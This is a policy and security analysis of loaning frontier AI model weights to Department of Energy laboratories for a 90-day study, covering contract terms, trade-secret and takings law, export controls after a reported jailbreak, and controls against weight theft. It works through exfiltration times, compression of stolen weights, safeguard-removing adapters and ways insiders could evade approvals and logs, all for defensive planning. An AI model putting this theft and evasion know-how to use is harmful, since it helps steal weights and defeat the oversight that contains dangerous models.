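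Developers have some reason to compromise. In the law firm Skadden's note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage for government contracts. They advise developers to work out in advance how to protect their intellectual property during a government review and which staff will need clearances.

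### How the law protects a company's secrets

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Closed weights fit this definition well. A developer that lent them without a confidentiality agreement could weaken its trade secret claim, since a court might doubt that it had taken reasonable steps. If a thief posted the weights online, the developer could sue the thief, but that would not make the weights secret again.

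The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Supreme Court held in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. The act is also poorly suited to the national laboratories because contractors employ the staff at 16 of the 17. Other laws punish those employees for stealing trade secrets but not for carelessness.

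A new Department of Energy (DOE) order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), narrows this gap. Approved on August 5, it requires laboratory contractors to handle a partner's protected information in accordance with the Trade Secrets Act. The requirement binds a contractor only once DOE has added it to the contract, so a developer should check the laboratory's contract with DOE.

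Public-records requests are a smaller danger. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. Weights should easily qualify if the developer has always kept them private and lent them under a promise of secrecy. Emails and draft reports about the model's flaws are more exposed, because nobody may have thought to mark them as confidential.

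Laboratories usually work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Each side contributes people, equipment or intellectual property, and the laboratory may not pay the company. CAISI has used one to study how to test models that must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The sample contracts in the Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026) also mention an "AI Bridge agreement" for use with the department's laboratories. A loan of weights might eventually use that form instead.

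The Department of Energy's *Model Short Form CRADA* (2016) is meant for projects worth up to $2 million, and companies have to accept it as written. A developer would want changes, so it would need a longer agreement, but the short form is a good guide to what DOE considers normal. It protects information a company developed at its own expense and marked as proprietary. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026), from the federally run National Energy Technology Laboratory, uses the same definition. Under DOE's form, both parties and the government get unlimited rights to anything unmarked, so if an engineer forgot to label a drive, the developer could lose far more than the project was worth.

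### Security, people and incidents

The developer would probably ask for a written minimum security standard and the right to inspect the site before delivery and during the study. It can't recall a stolen copy, so it has to find any weakness before a thief does. DOE would hesitate to let a company decide how a classified network should run, and an inspector might see secrets unrelated to the model. Two inspectors with clearances could resolve these concerns if they saw only the machine, its logs and its access list. A failed inspection would pause the study until the laboratory fixed the problem.

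A list of named people with access would be harder to agree on. DOE's short form lets a laboratory show a company's marked secrets to any federal employee covered by the Trade Secrets Act, without asking the company. NIST notes that evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests. Such broad access is reasonable for a technical report but too loose for model weights, which anyone with a copy can run. The developer would want a short list that included administrators and repair staff.

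The government can't let the developer choose its own examiners, because the developer might reject the most skeptical ones. Inspectors general also have legal powers that a research contract can't remove. The developer could have the right to object to a person for a stated reason, such as owning shares in a rival. A DOE official would then decide within two days.

The developer would want to hear about a suspected breach within hours, so that it could look for the same attacker on its own network. Counterintelligence officers might prefer silence while they watched a suspect, as the FBI did with Wen Ho Lee. The laboratory could tell one cleared person at the company that its copy of the weights might be exposed, without naming anyone. The developer should agree to warn the laboratory in the same way, because a flaw that let a thief steal the original might also exist at the laboratory.

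### Outputs and altered copies

Most developers would want to limit use of the weights to the agreed study and forbid the laboratory from training other models on the model's outputs, because a rival can cheaply reproduce some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. DOE's laboratories, however, build their own models and would like to reuse good data. A complete ban would also hinder the study itself, since scientists have to train probes on the model's internal activity and often train another model to grade answers. The agreement should allow these tools and require the laboratory to delete them with the weights unless the developer agrees otherwise.

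The standard rules give developers weak protection for altered copies. Under DOE's short form, a retrained version would probably count as information generated by the project. Each party can mark only what its own employees produce, so if laboratory scientists retrained the model, the developer would depend on them to mark the result. The form protects generated information for at most five years. The August order allows up to 30, but the laboratory and company must justify the period in writing and DOE must approve it.

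A short retraining leaves most of what a model learned intact, so the retrained model is still mostly the developer's work. The agreement should therefore treat every version as the developer's proprietary information, whoever made it. Berkeley Lab's *LBNL Model CRADA* (2018) has an annex for the intellectual property that each side brings, where the developer could list the original weights and all versions derived from them.

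The government could not return a version of the model trained on classified data, even if the developer owned it, but the developer would not need it back. Ownership would mainly let the developer stop the laboratory from using that version for anything else, and both sides could agree that the laboratory would destroy it.

### Publication

DOE's short form calls for an initial public abstract and a final report to DOE. The developer would want to read both first, to protect trade secrets and because a published method for defeating the model's safeguards could help attackers before the developer had fixed the problem. A veto would go too far, since the developer could use it to suppress an embarrassing result.

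A useful precedent is Anthropic's terms with METR, which allow redactions only in a few narrow categories. A laboratory could give the developer 30 days to propose redacting details of the model's design, its training methods and any attack that still works. The laboratory should keep the final decision on everything else, and the published version should show where it made cuts. Officials who need to act on a dangerous finding should get it immediately.

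### Liability and recall

Liability is a serious problem because DOE's standard terms protect the laboratory from claims by the developer. The short form rules out claims for consequential damages, which would probably include most of the sales a developer lost after a theft. The August order also requires the company to indemnify the government and the contractor unless DOE approves an exception. This means the company must cover their costs if a third party sues over something arising from the agreement, so a developer whose model was stolen from a laboratory could also have to pay part of the laboratory's legal bills.

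Federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay money that Congress has not provided, and a contractor could hardly afford to replace a frontier model from its fee. A more realistic arrangement would cap the contractor's liability. The contractor would pay a fixed amount if its breach of the agreed security rules let a thief in, and the developer would insure the rest or accept the risk.

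If the yearly risk of theft is 3%, as assumed earlier, a copy held for 90 days has about a 0.74% chance of being stolen. If the theft cost the developer $200 million, the expected loss would be about $1.5 million. A large company could afford that, but nobody knows the true risk, and the loss could be many times larger if the model was new and dangerous, so an insurer might well refuse to cover it.

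The developer would also want the right to recall the model at any time. Under DOE's short-form agreement, either party can terminate by giving written notice, and the number of days' notice is left blank for negotiation. An unlimited right of recall would let a developer stop the study just before an experiment that might embarrass it. A fairer agreement would allow an immediate halt after a security failure and otherwise leave the copy in place until the agreed date. If the developer ended the study for any other reason, the laboratory could report that the developer had done so.

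The duty to destroy the copy has to be separate from the duty of secrecy. Under the short form, secrecy duties end if the information becomes known through no fault of either party. Without a separate clause, a laboratory might argue that it could keep its copy after a thief published the weights.

### Laboratories that work with a developer's rivals

Anthropic would be concerned about sending weights to Los Alamos, which runs an OpenAI model, or to Livermore, which has piloted Grok. Scientists there could learn how Claude works and later help a competitor without copying any files. The lab operator's parent company is also free to compete with the developer for federal research contracts.

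Existing conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover money. For example, Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) deals with the financial interests of staff who work on company agreements, and some of those interests need DOE's approval in advance. A scientist with no shares in any AI company could still carry a useful idea from one project to the next.

The developer could ask the laboratory to keep the study team away from rivals' models for a year. The government would find it hard to spare the team from that work, because few people understand both nuclear weapons and the internals of language models. A better, narrower rule would let the team test rivals' models but bar it from helping to build or improve them during the study and for six months afterward.

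The standard terms could also give the developer an unfair advantage over its rivals. A CRADA gives the developer the option of an exclusive license to inventions by the laboratory's staff in a field agreed beforehand. If the staff found a better way to expose a model's hidden objectives, the developer could keep other companies from using it. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the government can require that others be licensed on reasonable terms, but only in limited circumstances. The laboratory should define the field narrowly enough to leave safety methods open to everyone.

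### Use beyond the study

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why a developer might doubt that the government would keep to an agreed use. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The label bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also planned to phase out the government's use of it over six months. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian," according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and two lawsuits were still pending in May.

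The argument for letting the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes is that laws and elected officials, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. A commander who relies on a model also can't plan well if the company may forbid a lawful operation. That is a good reason for the military not to buy a tool with such limits, but a much weaker reason to punish the company for offering one.

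The government broadened its position on June 5, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Lau and colleagues report that agencies must now end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Under a literal reading of the memorandum, a clause restricting a laboratory to study is such a limit. Yet Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days earlier, lists "use" among the subjects on which a developer can expect protection. The agreement can most easily avoid this conflict by describing the weights as research material on loan rather than a tool the government has bought.

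A developer would have less power to limit a model to study after handing over the weights, because enforcement on an air-gapped machine would depend on the laboratory's logs and on inspectors who could read them. Los Alamos scientists quickly came to rely on o3, so laboratory staff might begin using a model for ordinary work even if nobody intended to break the agreement.

### The June 2026 export controls

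The export controls on two Claude models raise a different worry, that the government might use a finding against the developer. Lau and colleagues report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow flaw didn't justify pulling both models from the public. The Commerce Department then imposed the controls, which led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide.

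The administration worried that users could get around the safeguards of very capable models. Officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On June 26 the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and four days later it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company failed to meet its commitments.

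The government had a legitimate reason to act quickly if the flaw was serious. But members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, and Anthropic argued that any process for blocking a model should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Without published criteria, outsiders can't judge whether the response was proportionate.

A weight study would almost certainly produce a more alarming result than the one that led to the controls. Scientists who can retrain a model can usually remove its safeguards, but that doesn't mean a customer using the released model could. A developer would therefore want every report to state what access each finding required, so that officials didn't mistake the result of retraining for a jailbreak anyone could use.

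The developer might also ask the government not to use the study as grounds for imposing controls. DOE couldn't promise that on behalf of Commerce, and such a promise would be wrong if scientists found a real danger. DOE could instead promise that, except in an emergency, it would show the developer the evidence and let it reply before sending the report to other agencies.

### Whether compulsion would be a taking

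S. 2938 would remove most of the developer's bargaining power by requiring it to provide weights on request. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register pesticides. It objected when the law let the agency publish some of the data and use them to consider competitors' applications.

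Whether there was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so publishing them or using them for a competitor could be a taking. The Court found no taking of data submitted before 1972, because the government had made no such promise and the Court did not think the Trade Secrets Act supplied one. It also found no taking of data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew how EPA could use them and submitted them in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide. The present pesticide law, as reproduced by OpenJurist, still lets companies mark their trade secrets and generally forbids EPA to publish them.

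By this reasoning, the lack of confidentiality terms in the U.S. Senate bill would leave developers' weights less protected. It would also weaken their claim for payment, because the government would have broken no promise. In addition, a company that trained a model after the bill became law would have known that DOE could ask for it.

Developers would have two good replies. First, Monsanto could keep its data by not registering the pesticide, but S. 2938 would fine a company for withholding requested materials even if it had not released the model, which is hard to describe as a voluntary exchange. Second, in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for crops it made them set aside. The growers could have avoided the rule by leaving the raisin market, but the Court did not regard selling raisins as a special government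 benefit. It distinguished Monsanto's case as one about hazardous products. The outcome could therefore depend a great deal on whether a court considered a frontier model a hazardous product, like a pesticide, or something closer to raisins.

Even so, a developer would probably lose a takings claim if DOE only tested the model, kept it secret and deleted it, because the company would still have its weights and could sell access to them. Its claim would be much stronger if DOE gave the weights to a rival or kept using them for other work, especially if the company had trained the model before the law passed. Theft by foreign spies would be harder to classify as a taking, because the government would not have intended it.

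A successful takings claim would normally bring compensation and would not stop the transfer. In Monsanto's case, the Court expected the company to seek payment afterward. The takings clause is therefore a poor substitute for security terms. Congress could avoid much of the dispute by promising confidentiality, limiting use to testing, and applying the duty only to models that a company plans to release. That last limit would deny DOE access to models used only inside a company.

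### Terms for a 90-day study

The table is a starting point for a voluntary agreement between one developer and one laboratory, and its numbers are suggestions. The last column shows which subjects the executive order mentions and which are inferred.

| Term | Proposed clause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and length | 90 days from delivery, at one site, to answer the questions in an annex | Inferred |
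| Security | SL4 protection before delivery; two cleared inspectors; a failed inspection pauses the study | Order mentions cybersecurity; details inferred |
| People | At most 30 named people, including administrators; DOE decides on objections within two days | Order mentions insider risk; details inferred |
| Use | The agreed study only; any other use needs a new agreement | Order mentions use; details inferred |
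| Outputs | No training of other models, except tools the study needs | Inferred |
| Altered copies | The developer owns every version; none leaves the approved machine | Order mentions intellectual property; details inferred |
| Rivals | The team may test rivals' models but not help build them, during the study and for six months after | Inferred |
| Publication | The developer has 30 days to propose redactions in agreed categories; the laboratory decides on the rest | Order mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure; details inferred |
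| Findings | Each report specifies the access needed; the developer may reply before other agencies see it, except in an emergency | Inferred |
| Incidents | Each side warns the other within 24 hours of a suspected theft | Inferred |
| Liability | A capped payment if the laboratory broke the security rules; no indemnity from the developer for theft of the laboratory's copy | Inferred; differs from DOE's default |
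| Recall | Immediate halt after a security failure; otherwise the laboratory destroys all copies after day 90 | Inferred |

The limit on how the government may use the model is the clause most likely to prevent an agreement. Liability involves more money, but OpenAI sent o3 to Los Alamos, so at least one developer has found a way to accept that risk. Anthropic gave up Pentagon work rather than allow every lawful use of its models, and the government responded by adopting a general policy of opposing such limits. If DOE can't promise in writing to use the model only for the study, the developer should keep the weights and offer the scientists a room at its own site.

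## Moving the weights, running the study and ending custody

Once a developer and a laboratory have agreed on terms, someone has to bring the model in, run it for a few months and then dispose of it. RAND's security levels cover much of this work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public plan for reaching Security Level 5 (SL5). It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who did not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and has no controls of its own for destroying storage media or responding to a theft.

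NIST has also released a first public draft on the security of AI data centers, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Neither draft is a finished standard, so the developer and the laboratory would have to write the measures they want into their own agreement.

### Delivering the files

Sending the weights on encrypted drives by courier, as OpenAI did for Los Alamos, is better than sending them over an encrypted network connection. At SL2, RAND permits a network transfer as long as nobody sends unencrypted weights over a public channel. But an air-gapped machine has to receive the weights on drives anyway, so using a network would only add another computer from which someone could steal them.

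Before the drives leave, the developer should encrypt the files with a 256-bit key, the minimum that RAND sets for stored weights at SL2. It should also calculate a checksum, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one bit of the files did. When the drives arrive, the laboratory examines the seals, checks the serial numbers against the developer's list and recalculates the checksum. The developer sends the key only after these checks, by a different route and with different people.

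A matching checksum shows that the files did not change in transit, but the developer could still have sent the wrong model. To check, the laboratory can run the same few hundred prompts on its copy and the developer's, with random variation turned off. The answers won't be identical, because different chips round numbers differently, but they should be close.

The laboratory also has to protect itself from harmful files in the delivery. Some common file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens them, so the laboratory should require a format that holds only numbers. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping all incoming data in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes screening.

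The easiest mistake at this step is to leave a copy of the weights on the staging machine or on a delivery drive left in a drawer. Signs of this include a staging disk that is fuller after the transfer than before and a drive missing from the inventory. A failed checksum probably means a copying error, but the laboratory should still destroy the faulty set before it accepts a replacement, or one delivery will have created two copies.

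### Getting the model to run

Developers write their software for particular chips. Google's models, for example, run mainly on chips that Google designed, while Venado uses Nvidia chips. A laboratory with the wrong chips can buy the right ones, or the developer can rewrite the hardware-dependent parts of its software. The developer could also ship a server with everything already installed. DOE would have to approve that server for classified work and might never be able to return it, but it would fit RAND's SL3 rule that machines holding weights should not also be used for less secure work. That rule would be hard to meet on a supercomputer that hundreds of scientists share for other work.

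If rewriting the software took six weeks of a 90-day loan, the scientists would have less than seven weeks left for their study, and the weights would have been exposed to theft during the rewrite. The engineers can avoid this by testing the software before the weights arrive, using a file of random numbers with the same structure. The output would be nonsense, but they would find out whether the software worked.

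A bad conversion can also produce a model that runs but is slightly worse than the original. Scientists might then report that the model can't do something when the fault is in their installation. Before starting the study, the laboratory should run an ordinary benchmark and compare its score with the developer's. A gap of a few tenths of a point could be rounding, but one of several points probably means a bug.

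The software also needs protection. To run the model, the laboratory needs code that reveals the model's design, and to retrain it, the laboratory also needs some of the developer's training code. RAND notes that a model's design is much smaller than its weights and far easier to steal. A connection that would take three months to send out a terabyte of weights would send a megabyte of code in eight seconds.

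Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting such methods as a separate job that needs measures beyond securing the weights. The experts they consulted rated recruitment and careless talk as highly feasible ways to steal methods, even for the least capable attackers. A laboratory could therefore guard the weights very well and still lose the methods in either of these ways.

The developer could send only a compiled program, which a computer can run but people find hard to read. The laboratory would then have to trust software it could not inspect, and a dishonest developer could make that software behave differently during a test. As a compromise, two cleared scientists could read the source code at the developer's office, watch the engineers compile it and take the checksum of the result back to the laboratory. Few people would see the code, and the laboratory would know from the checksum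 that it was running the program its scientists had read. The restriction on who sees the code would have failed if pieces of it later turned up in notebooks or on office computers.

### Keys, approvals and logs

Encryption protects a stored drive only if a thief can't also get the key. The developer or the laboratory could keep the key, or each could hold part of it.

To split a key in two, the developer generates a random number as long as the key, keeps it, and gives the laboratory the key minus that number, using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own number, but adding the two numbers the same way restores it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend splitting keys this way or requiring several people to approve each operation. They would also require at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff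 for any operation on the weights.

A two-way split of the key gives the developer a veto, because the laboratory would need the developer's part every time it restarted the machine. The veto protects the developer if the government tries to keep the model, but it also lets the developer stop a study that is going badly for it. A three-way split would remove the veto by letting any two parties recover the key. The key is the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and the developer, the laboratory and a DOE official outside the laboratory each get one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. The laboratory and the DOE official could then restart the machine without the developer, so a developer that feared misuse would probably insist on the two-way split.

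At SL5, RAND would allow no backup method for recovering a lost key. This rule is risky for a developer whose only copy of a model depends on the key, but it is easy to accept for a borrowed copy, because the developer can send the model again if the laboratory loses its part of the key.

Splitting the key gives little protection once the model is running, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. An administrator who can read the machine's memory may then be able to copy them. RAND addresses this at SL3 by letting people work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. For retraining, RAND suggests two functions. One takes numerical inputs to the model and returns the final results, and the other takes the gradients of those results and returns the gradients of the inputs.

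Some functions are more dangerous than they look. RAND gives the example of code that returns the weight at a position the user specifies. One weight is useless on its own, but a script making a million requests a second could collect a trillion weights in under 12 days.

Scientists looking for hidden objectives would need more than RAND's two functions, since they want to record activity in the middle of the model. In 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether anyone could run a model at SL5 at all. The 2026 draft allows running models, retraining them and researching their internals inside "weight enclaves," which are isolated groups of machines on an air-gapped network. But every program has to pass testing and carry a digital signature before it runs, and the draft bans writing and running code interactively inside the enclave.

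That ban would remove the main advantage of having a full copy, the freedom to improvise. Letting scientists combine approved operations as they like would not fully solve the problem. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine individually harmless operations to leak data. For a short study on a machine with no outside connection, the laboratory could reasonably depart from the draft by letting scientists write code freely inside the machine and applying its strictest checks to whatever leaves.

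Two people should have to approve removing a file, adding a user, changing the software or opening the equipment rack. The draft also calls for at least two authorized people to be in the room at all times, and for entrances with two interlocking doors, which would have stopped Wen Ho Lee from following colleagues in. The second approver may start approving requests without checking them. This has probably happened if approvals arrive within seconds or the same two people always approve each other's requests. The laboratory can rotate the pairs and occasionally submit a test request that anyone paying attention would refuse.

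Every action also needs a record that administrators can't change. From SL2, RAND requires logs that accept new entries but no edits, and at SL4 it adds hardware protection. One way to detect edits is to include in each entry a checksum of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its checksum no longer matches the one in the next entry. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later checksum, so the laboratory should give the latest one to the developer's inspector each week. The inspector could then detect changes to earlier weeks. The log still can't show what someone did while the machine was off, so the laboratory should investigate any unexplained restart or gap in the timestamps the same day.

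### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing, the technique behind the secure enclaves described earlier, is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed it was a promising next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

In a paper on running models confidentially, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe two ways to extend an enclave to AI chips. The chip can have the protection built in, or software can connect it to an enclave on the computer's ordinary processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to protect itself, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the computer still can't read the weights. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this, because the chips depend on an enclave in the ordinary processor to isolate memory and verify code.

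Manufacturers of current chips also don't claim that confidential computing protects against physical attack. This is the most serious gap for a laboratory copy because the developer wants protection from the people who have the machine, and some of them could open it and attach equipment. Confidential computing adds useful protection, but the laboratory still needs a secure room, where guards and two-person rules make such an attack much harder.

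Better chips will take years because manufacturers have to design these features in. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, wants US developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. Developers and laboratories would have to tell manufacturers what they need long before that choice.

Even with better chips, enclaves would suit fixed tests better than open-ended research. If scientists need to record the model's activity and retrain it, the enclave has to let some of that information out, and the developer must again rely on the laboratory's staff and physical security to protect it.

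### How quickly the weights could leave

The time needed to copy a model over a network is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second, which is longer than a 90-day study.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking models by well over 16 times with little loss of quality. A thief can compress a model more than usual because the stolen file doesn't have to run efficiently. At 16 times, one terabyte becomes 62.5 gigabytes.

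| Route | Full terabyte | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| Network at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| Network at 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| Portable drive writing 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 1 minute |

The estimated transfer times for compressed weights may be too low if the developer already stores the model in a compact format. If the 16-fold compression figure assumes two bytes per weight, a model stored at one byte per weight might shrink only eightfold. Transferring it at one megabit per second would then take about 12 days, still well within a 90-day study.

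Limiting the total data that leaves a laboratory is safer than limiting the transfer speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A laboratory that allowed 5 gigabytes out during a study could lose at most 8% of the compressed file in the table. That would be ample for written results, since text compresses much better than weights do.

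It would be far too small for recordings of the model's internal activity. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 numbers per layer for each word or part of a word, at two bytes per number, would generate about 2 gigabytes while reading 1,000 words. Recordings from 500 such texts would fill a terabyte, as much as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and say that a site where this isn't true needs other controls. A weight study would need those controls unless the scientists analyze the recordings inside and take out only the results.

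Outflow limits also can't protect keys. A 256-bit key would cross even a very slow connection in a fraction of a second, so someone who already had the encrypted drives would need almost no bandwidth to complete the theft. This is one reason the draft calls for shielded equipment racks, since spies can sometimes pick up the faint radio signals that electronics give off.

On an air-gapped site, the bottom row of the table matters most, so controls on ports and racks protect the weights more than a slow connection does. The laboratory should also keep failed drives for destruction instead of returning them to the manufacturer under warranty, and regularly check the serial number of every drive in the machine. At SL5, RAND would forbid connecting an outside device even to fix a critical fault. The scientists might lose several days of work as a result, but a thief could use any exception to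 the rule.

Network limits matter again if the classified network connects several sites, as NNSA's new cloud is meant to. An air gap keeps the weights off the internet, but a thief could copy them to a less guarded machine on the same classified network and carry them out from there.

### Which results can leave

Scores and written findings can usually leave after a short review, but anything that contains part of the model needs much more care.

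| Output | Main risk | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Data hidden in extra digits | Round them, then release |
| Written findings | Attacks that still work; details of the model's design | Release after review |
| Transcripts | Dangerous instructions or classified facts | Review each one; release excerpts |
| Recorded internal activity | Clues to the weights and to secret test questions | Analyze inside; release summaries |
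| Tools trained on the model | Abilities or data copied from the model | Keep inside unless a specialist clears them |
| Modified weights | Loss of the model itself | Never release |

Under the last rule, the laboratory should also treat "adapters" as modified weights. An adapter is a file that stores the changes from retraining separately from the model, and it may be only a hundredth or a thousandth of the model's size. It is useless alone, but anyone who also had the original weights could use it to remove the safeguards in minutes. A 100-megabyte adapter would take about 13 minutes to transfer out of the laboratory at one megabit per second.

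Tools are the hardest to judge. A probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones may be a short list of numbers that reveals little about the model. But a second language model trained on thousands of the first one's answers could have picked up some of the first one's dangerous abilities. Someone who understands the method has to decide, and there may soon be more files than that person can read. A reviewer who approves whole folders and hasn't rejected anything for weeks has probably stopped reading the files.

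Classification is a separate obstacle. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. If a company's model produces such information, the transcript is classified even though the company had no access to secrets when it built the model. The laboratory then can't publish the result or show the transcript to the developer's uncleared engineers.

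A classified finding may never reach the people who could fix the problem. Cleared staff at the company could read it in an approved room, but they could not explain it to uncleared colleagues. Even a heavily edited version can reveal sensitive information. For example, reporting that the model answered question 12 correctly confirms that its answer is right.

The laboratory could instead use public sources to build an unclassified set of examples on the same subject, which the developer could use to train the model to refuse. It could also release a general result, such as the number of dangerous questions the model answered, if a classification officer agreed that the number revealed nothing classified. Before the study begins, the scientists and that officer should agree on what can be released, with examples, and set a deadline for decisions. Otherwise a cautious reviewer may classify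 everything. If the developer has heard nothing a month after a worrying test, it should ask whether the finding is stuck in review.

### Detecting a theft

A laboratory can't notice an extra copy of the weights unless it knows how many copies there should be. RAND requires an organization at SL2 either to block unauthorized copies or to search its network for them regularly. The search shouldn't rely on checksums alone, because a thief who changes one weight also changes the checksum. File size is a better clue, because few files on a research machine are larger than 50 gigabytes, and staff can check each of those and ask its owner what it contains. Someone could still split the model into hundreds of smaller files, so the search should also look for sudden growth in anyone's storage.

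At SL3, RAND recommends "honeypots," decoys that look valuable but that nobody has an honest reason to touch, which can catch someone who is looking around. The laboratory could put a large file of random numbers on the machine under the name of an unreleased model and set an alarm to go off whenever someone opens it. Backup software and inspectors would trigger the alarm at first. Staff should exempt those specific programs and people, because making the alarm less sensitive for everyone could let an intruder open the file unnoticed.

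If the model turns up elsewhere, fingerprints can help prove where it came from. One kind is a set of small changes the developer made to the weights of the laboratory's copy, but the developer needs the suspect weights to check for them. Another kind is in the model's behavior and can be checked through an API. The developer trains the laboratory's copy to give preset answers to, say, 20 secret prompts. If an unrelated model would give each preset answer 1% of the time, and the prompts are independent, its chance of matching five or more is less than 1 in 700,000. Five or more matches would therefore be strong evidence of theft, even if the thief had retrained the model enough to erase most of the fingerprint.

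Fingerprints of this kind would interfere with a search for hidden objectives, because the scientists might find a planted response and report it as suspicious. The developer could give the list of prompts in a sealed envelope to a DOE official outside the team, who would open it only if the team found something similar. Fingerprints are also useless against a thief who keeps outsiders from using the model, as a foreign intelligence service probably would.

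The laboratory needs a plan for the first hours after an alarm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends response plans that specifically cover AI incidents, including the theft of weights, and that allow for intruders who stay hidden for a long time. The laboratory therefore has to keep its logs for years after the study ends, because if it deleted them on day 90, it could not use them to investigate a theft discovered later.

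In the first hour, staff should disconnect the machine but leave it switched on, since cutting the power would erase evidence in its memory. They should also copy the logs and suspend access for everyone in the study. The laboratory's security office, DOE counterintelligence and the FBI should be told at once, and the developer should be told within the period set in its contract. The model's other custodians should hear the same day, because the thief may have used a flaw that they share. If the stolen model is good at hacking, officials should also warn power companies and major software makers so that they can begin fixing the weaknesses it would probably find. A false alarm would cause some embarrassment and delay research by a few days, which is much less harmful than responding a week late to a real theft.

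### Destroying the copy

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of its location and leaves the data on the drive until something else overwrites it. Overwriting is unreliable on modern solid-state drives, which spread data across spare memory that the user can't reach. Destroying the encryption key is quicker and more thorough. If the laboratory has only ever stored the weights encrypted, nobody can read them without the key. With a key split two ways, the developer can make the weights unreadable by destroying its own part, provided that nobody saved the complete key while the machine was running. With the three-way split, at least two holders have to destroy theirs.

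Destroying the encryption key doesn't help with weights that somebody saved unencrypted or under a different key, so the laboratory should also shred the drives into pieces too small to read while a representative of the developer watches. This is cheap if the study had its own drives. It is impractical on a shared supercomputer whose storage contains other scientists' work, so the laboratory has to plan for destruction when it installs the model.

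A study leaves much more to destroy than the original files. If scientists save a one-terabyte model every hour while they retrain it, they produce 24 terabytes a day. Copies may also remain on the staging machine, on failed drives and in automatic backups, which are the easiest to forget because nobody made them deliberately. If the backup system is as full after the cleanup as before, it probably still holds copies. The laboratory should keep its reports and logs, and the developer should keep the exact version of the model studied, so that someone can repeat an experiment if the results are disputed.

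When custody ends, the laboratory can show that the serial numbers of the shredded drives match its records, that the logs contain no unexplained exports, and that the people in charge have signed a statement. An inspector can run a stronger test on a particular machine by filling all of its memory and storage with random numbers and then having the machine return them. If every number comes back correctly, the machine has no room left for the weights, unless it contains a drive that the inspector doesn't know about.

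No test can prove that a copy doesn't exist somewhere else, because inspectors can search only the places they think of. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone made a secret copy, that the copy is equally likely to be inside or outside the laboratory, and that a search would find a copy inside 90% of the time. A search that found nothing would lower the chance of a secret copy to about 0.55%. Even a perfect search of the laboratory would lower it only to about 0.5%, because it would miss any copy outside. The developer should therefore keep testing suspicious models for its fingerprint after the laboratory has shredded the last drive.
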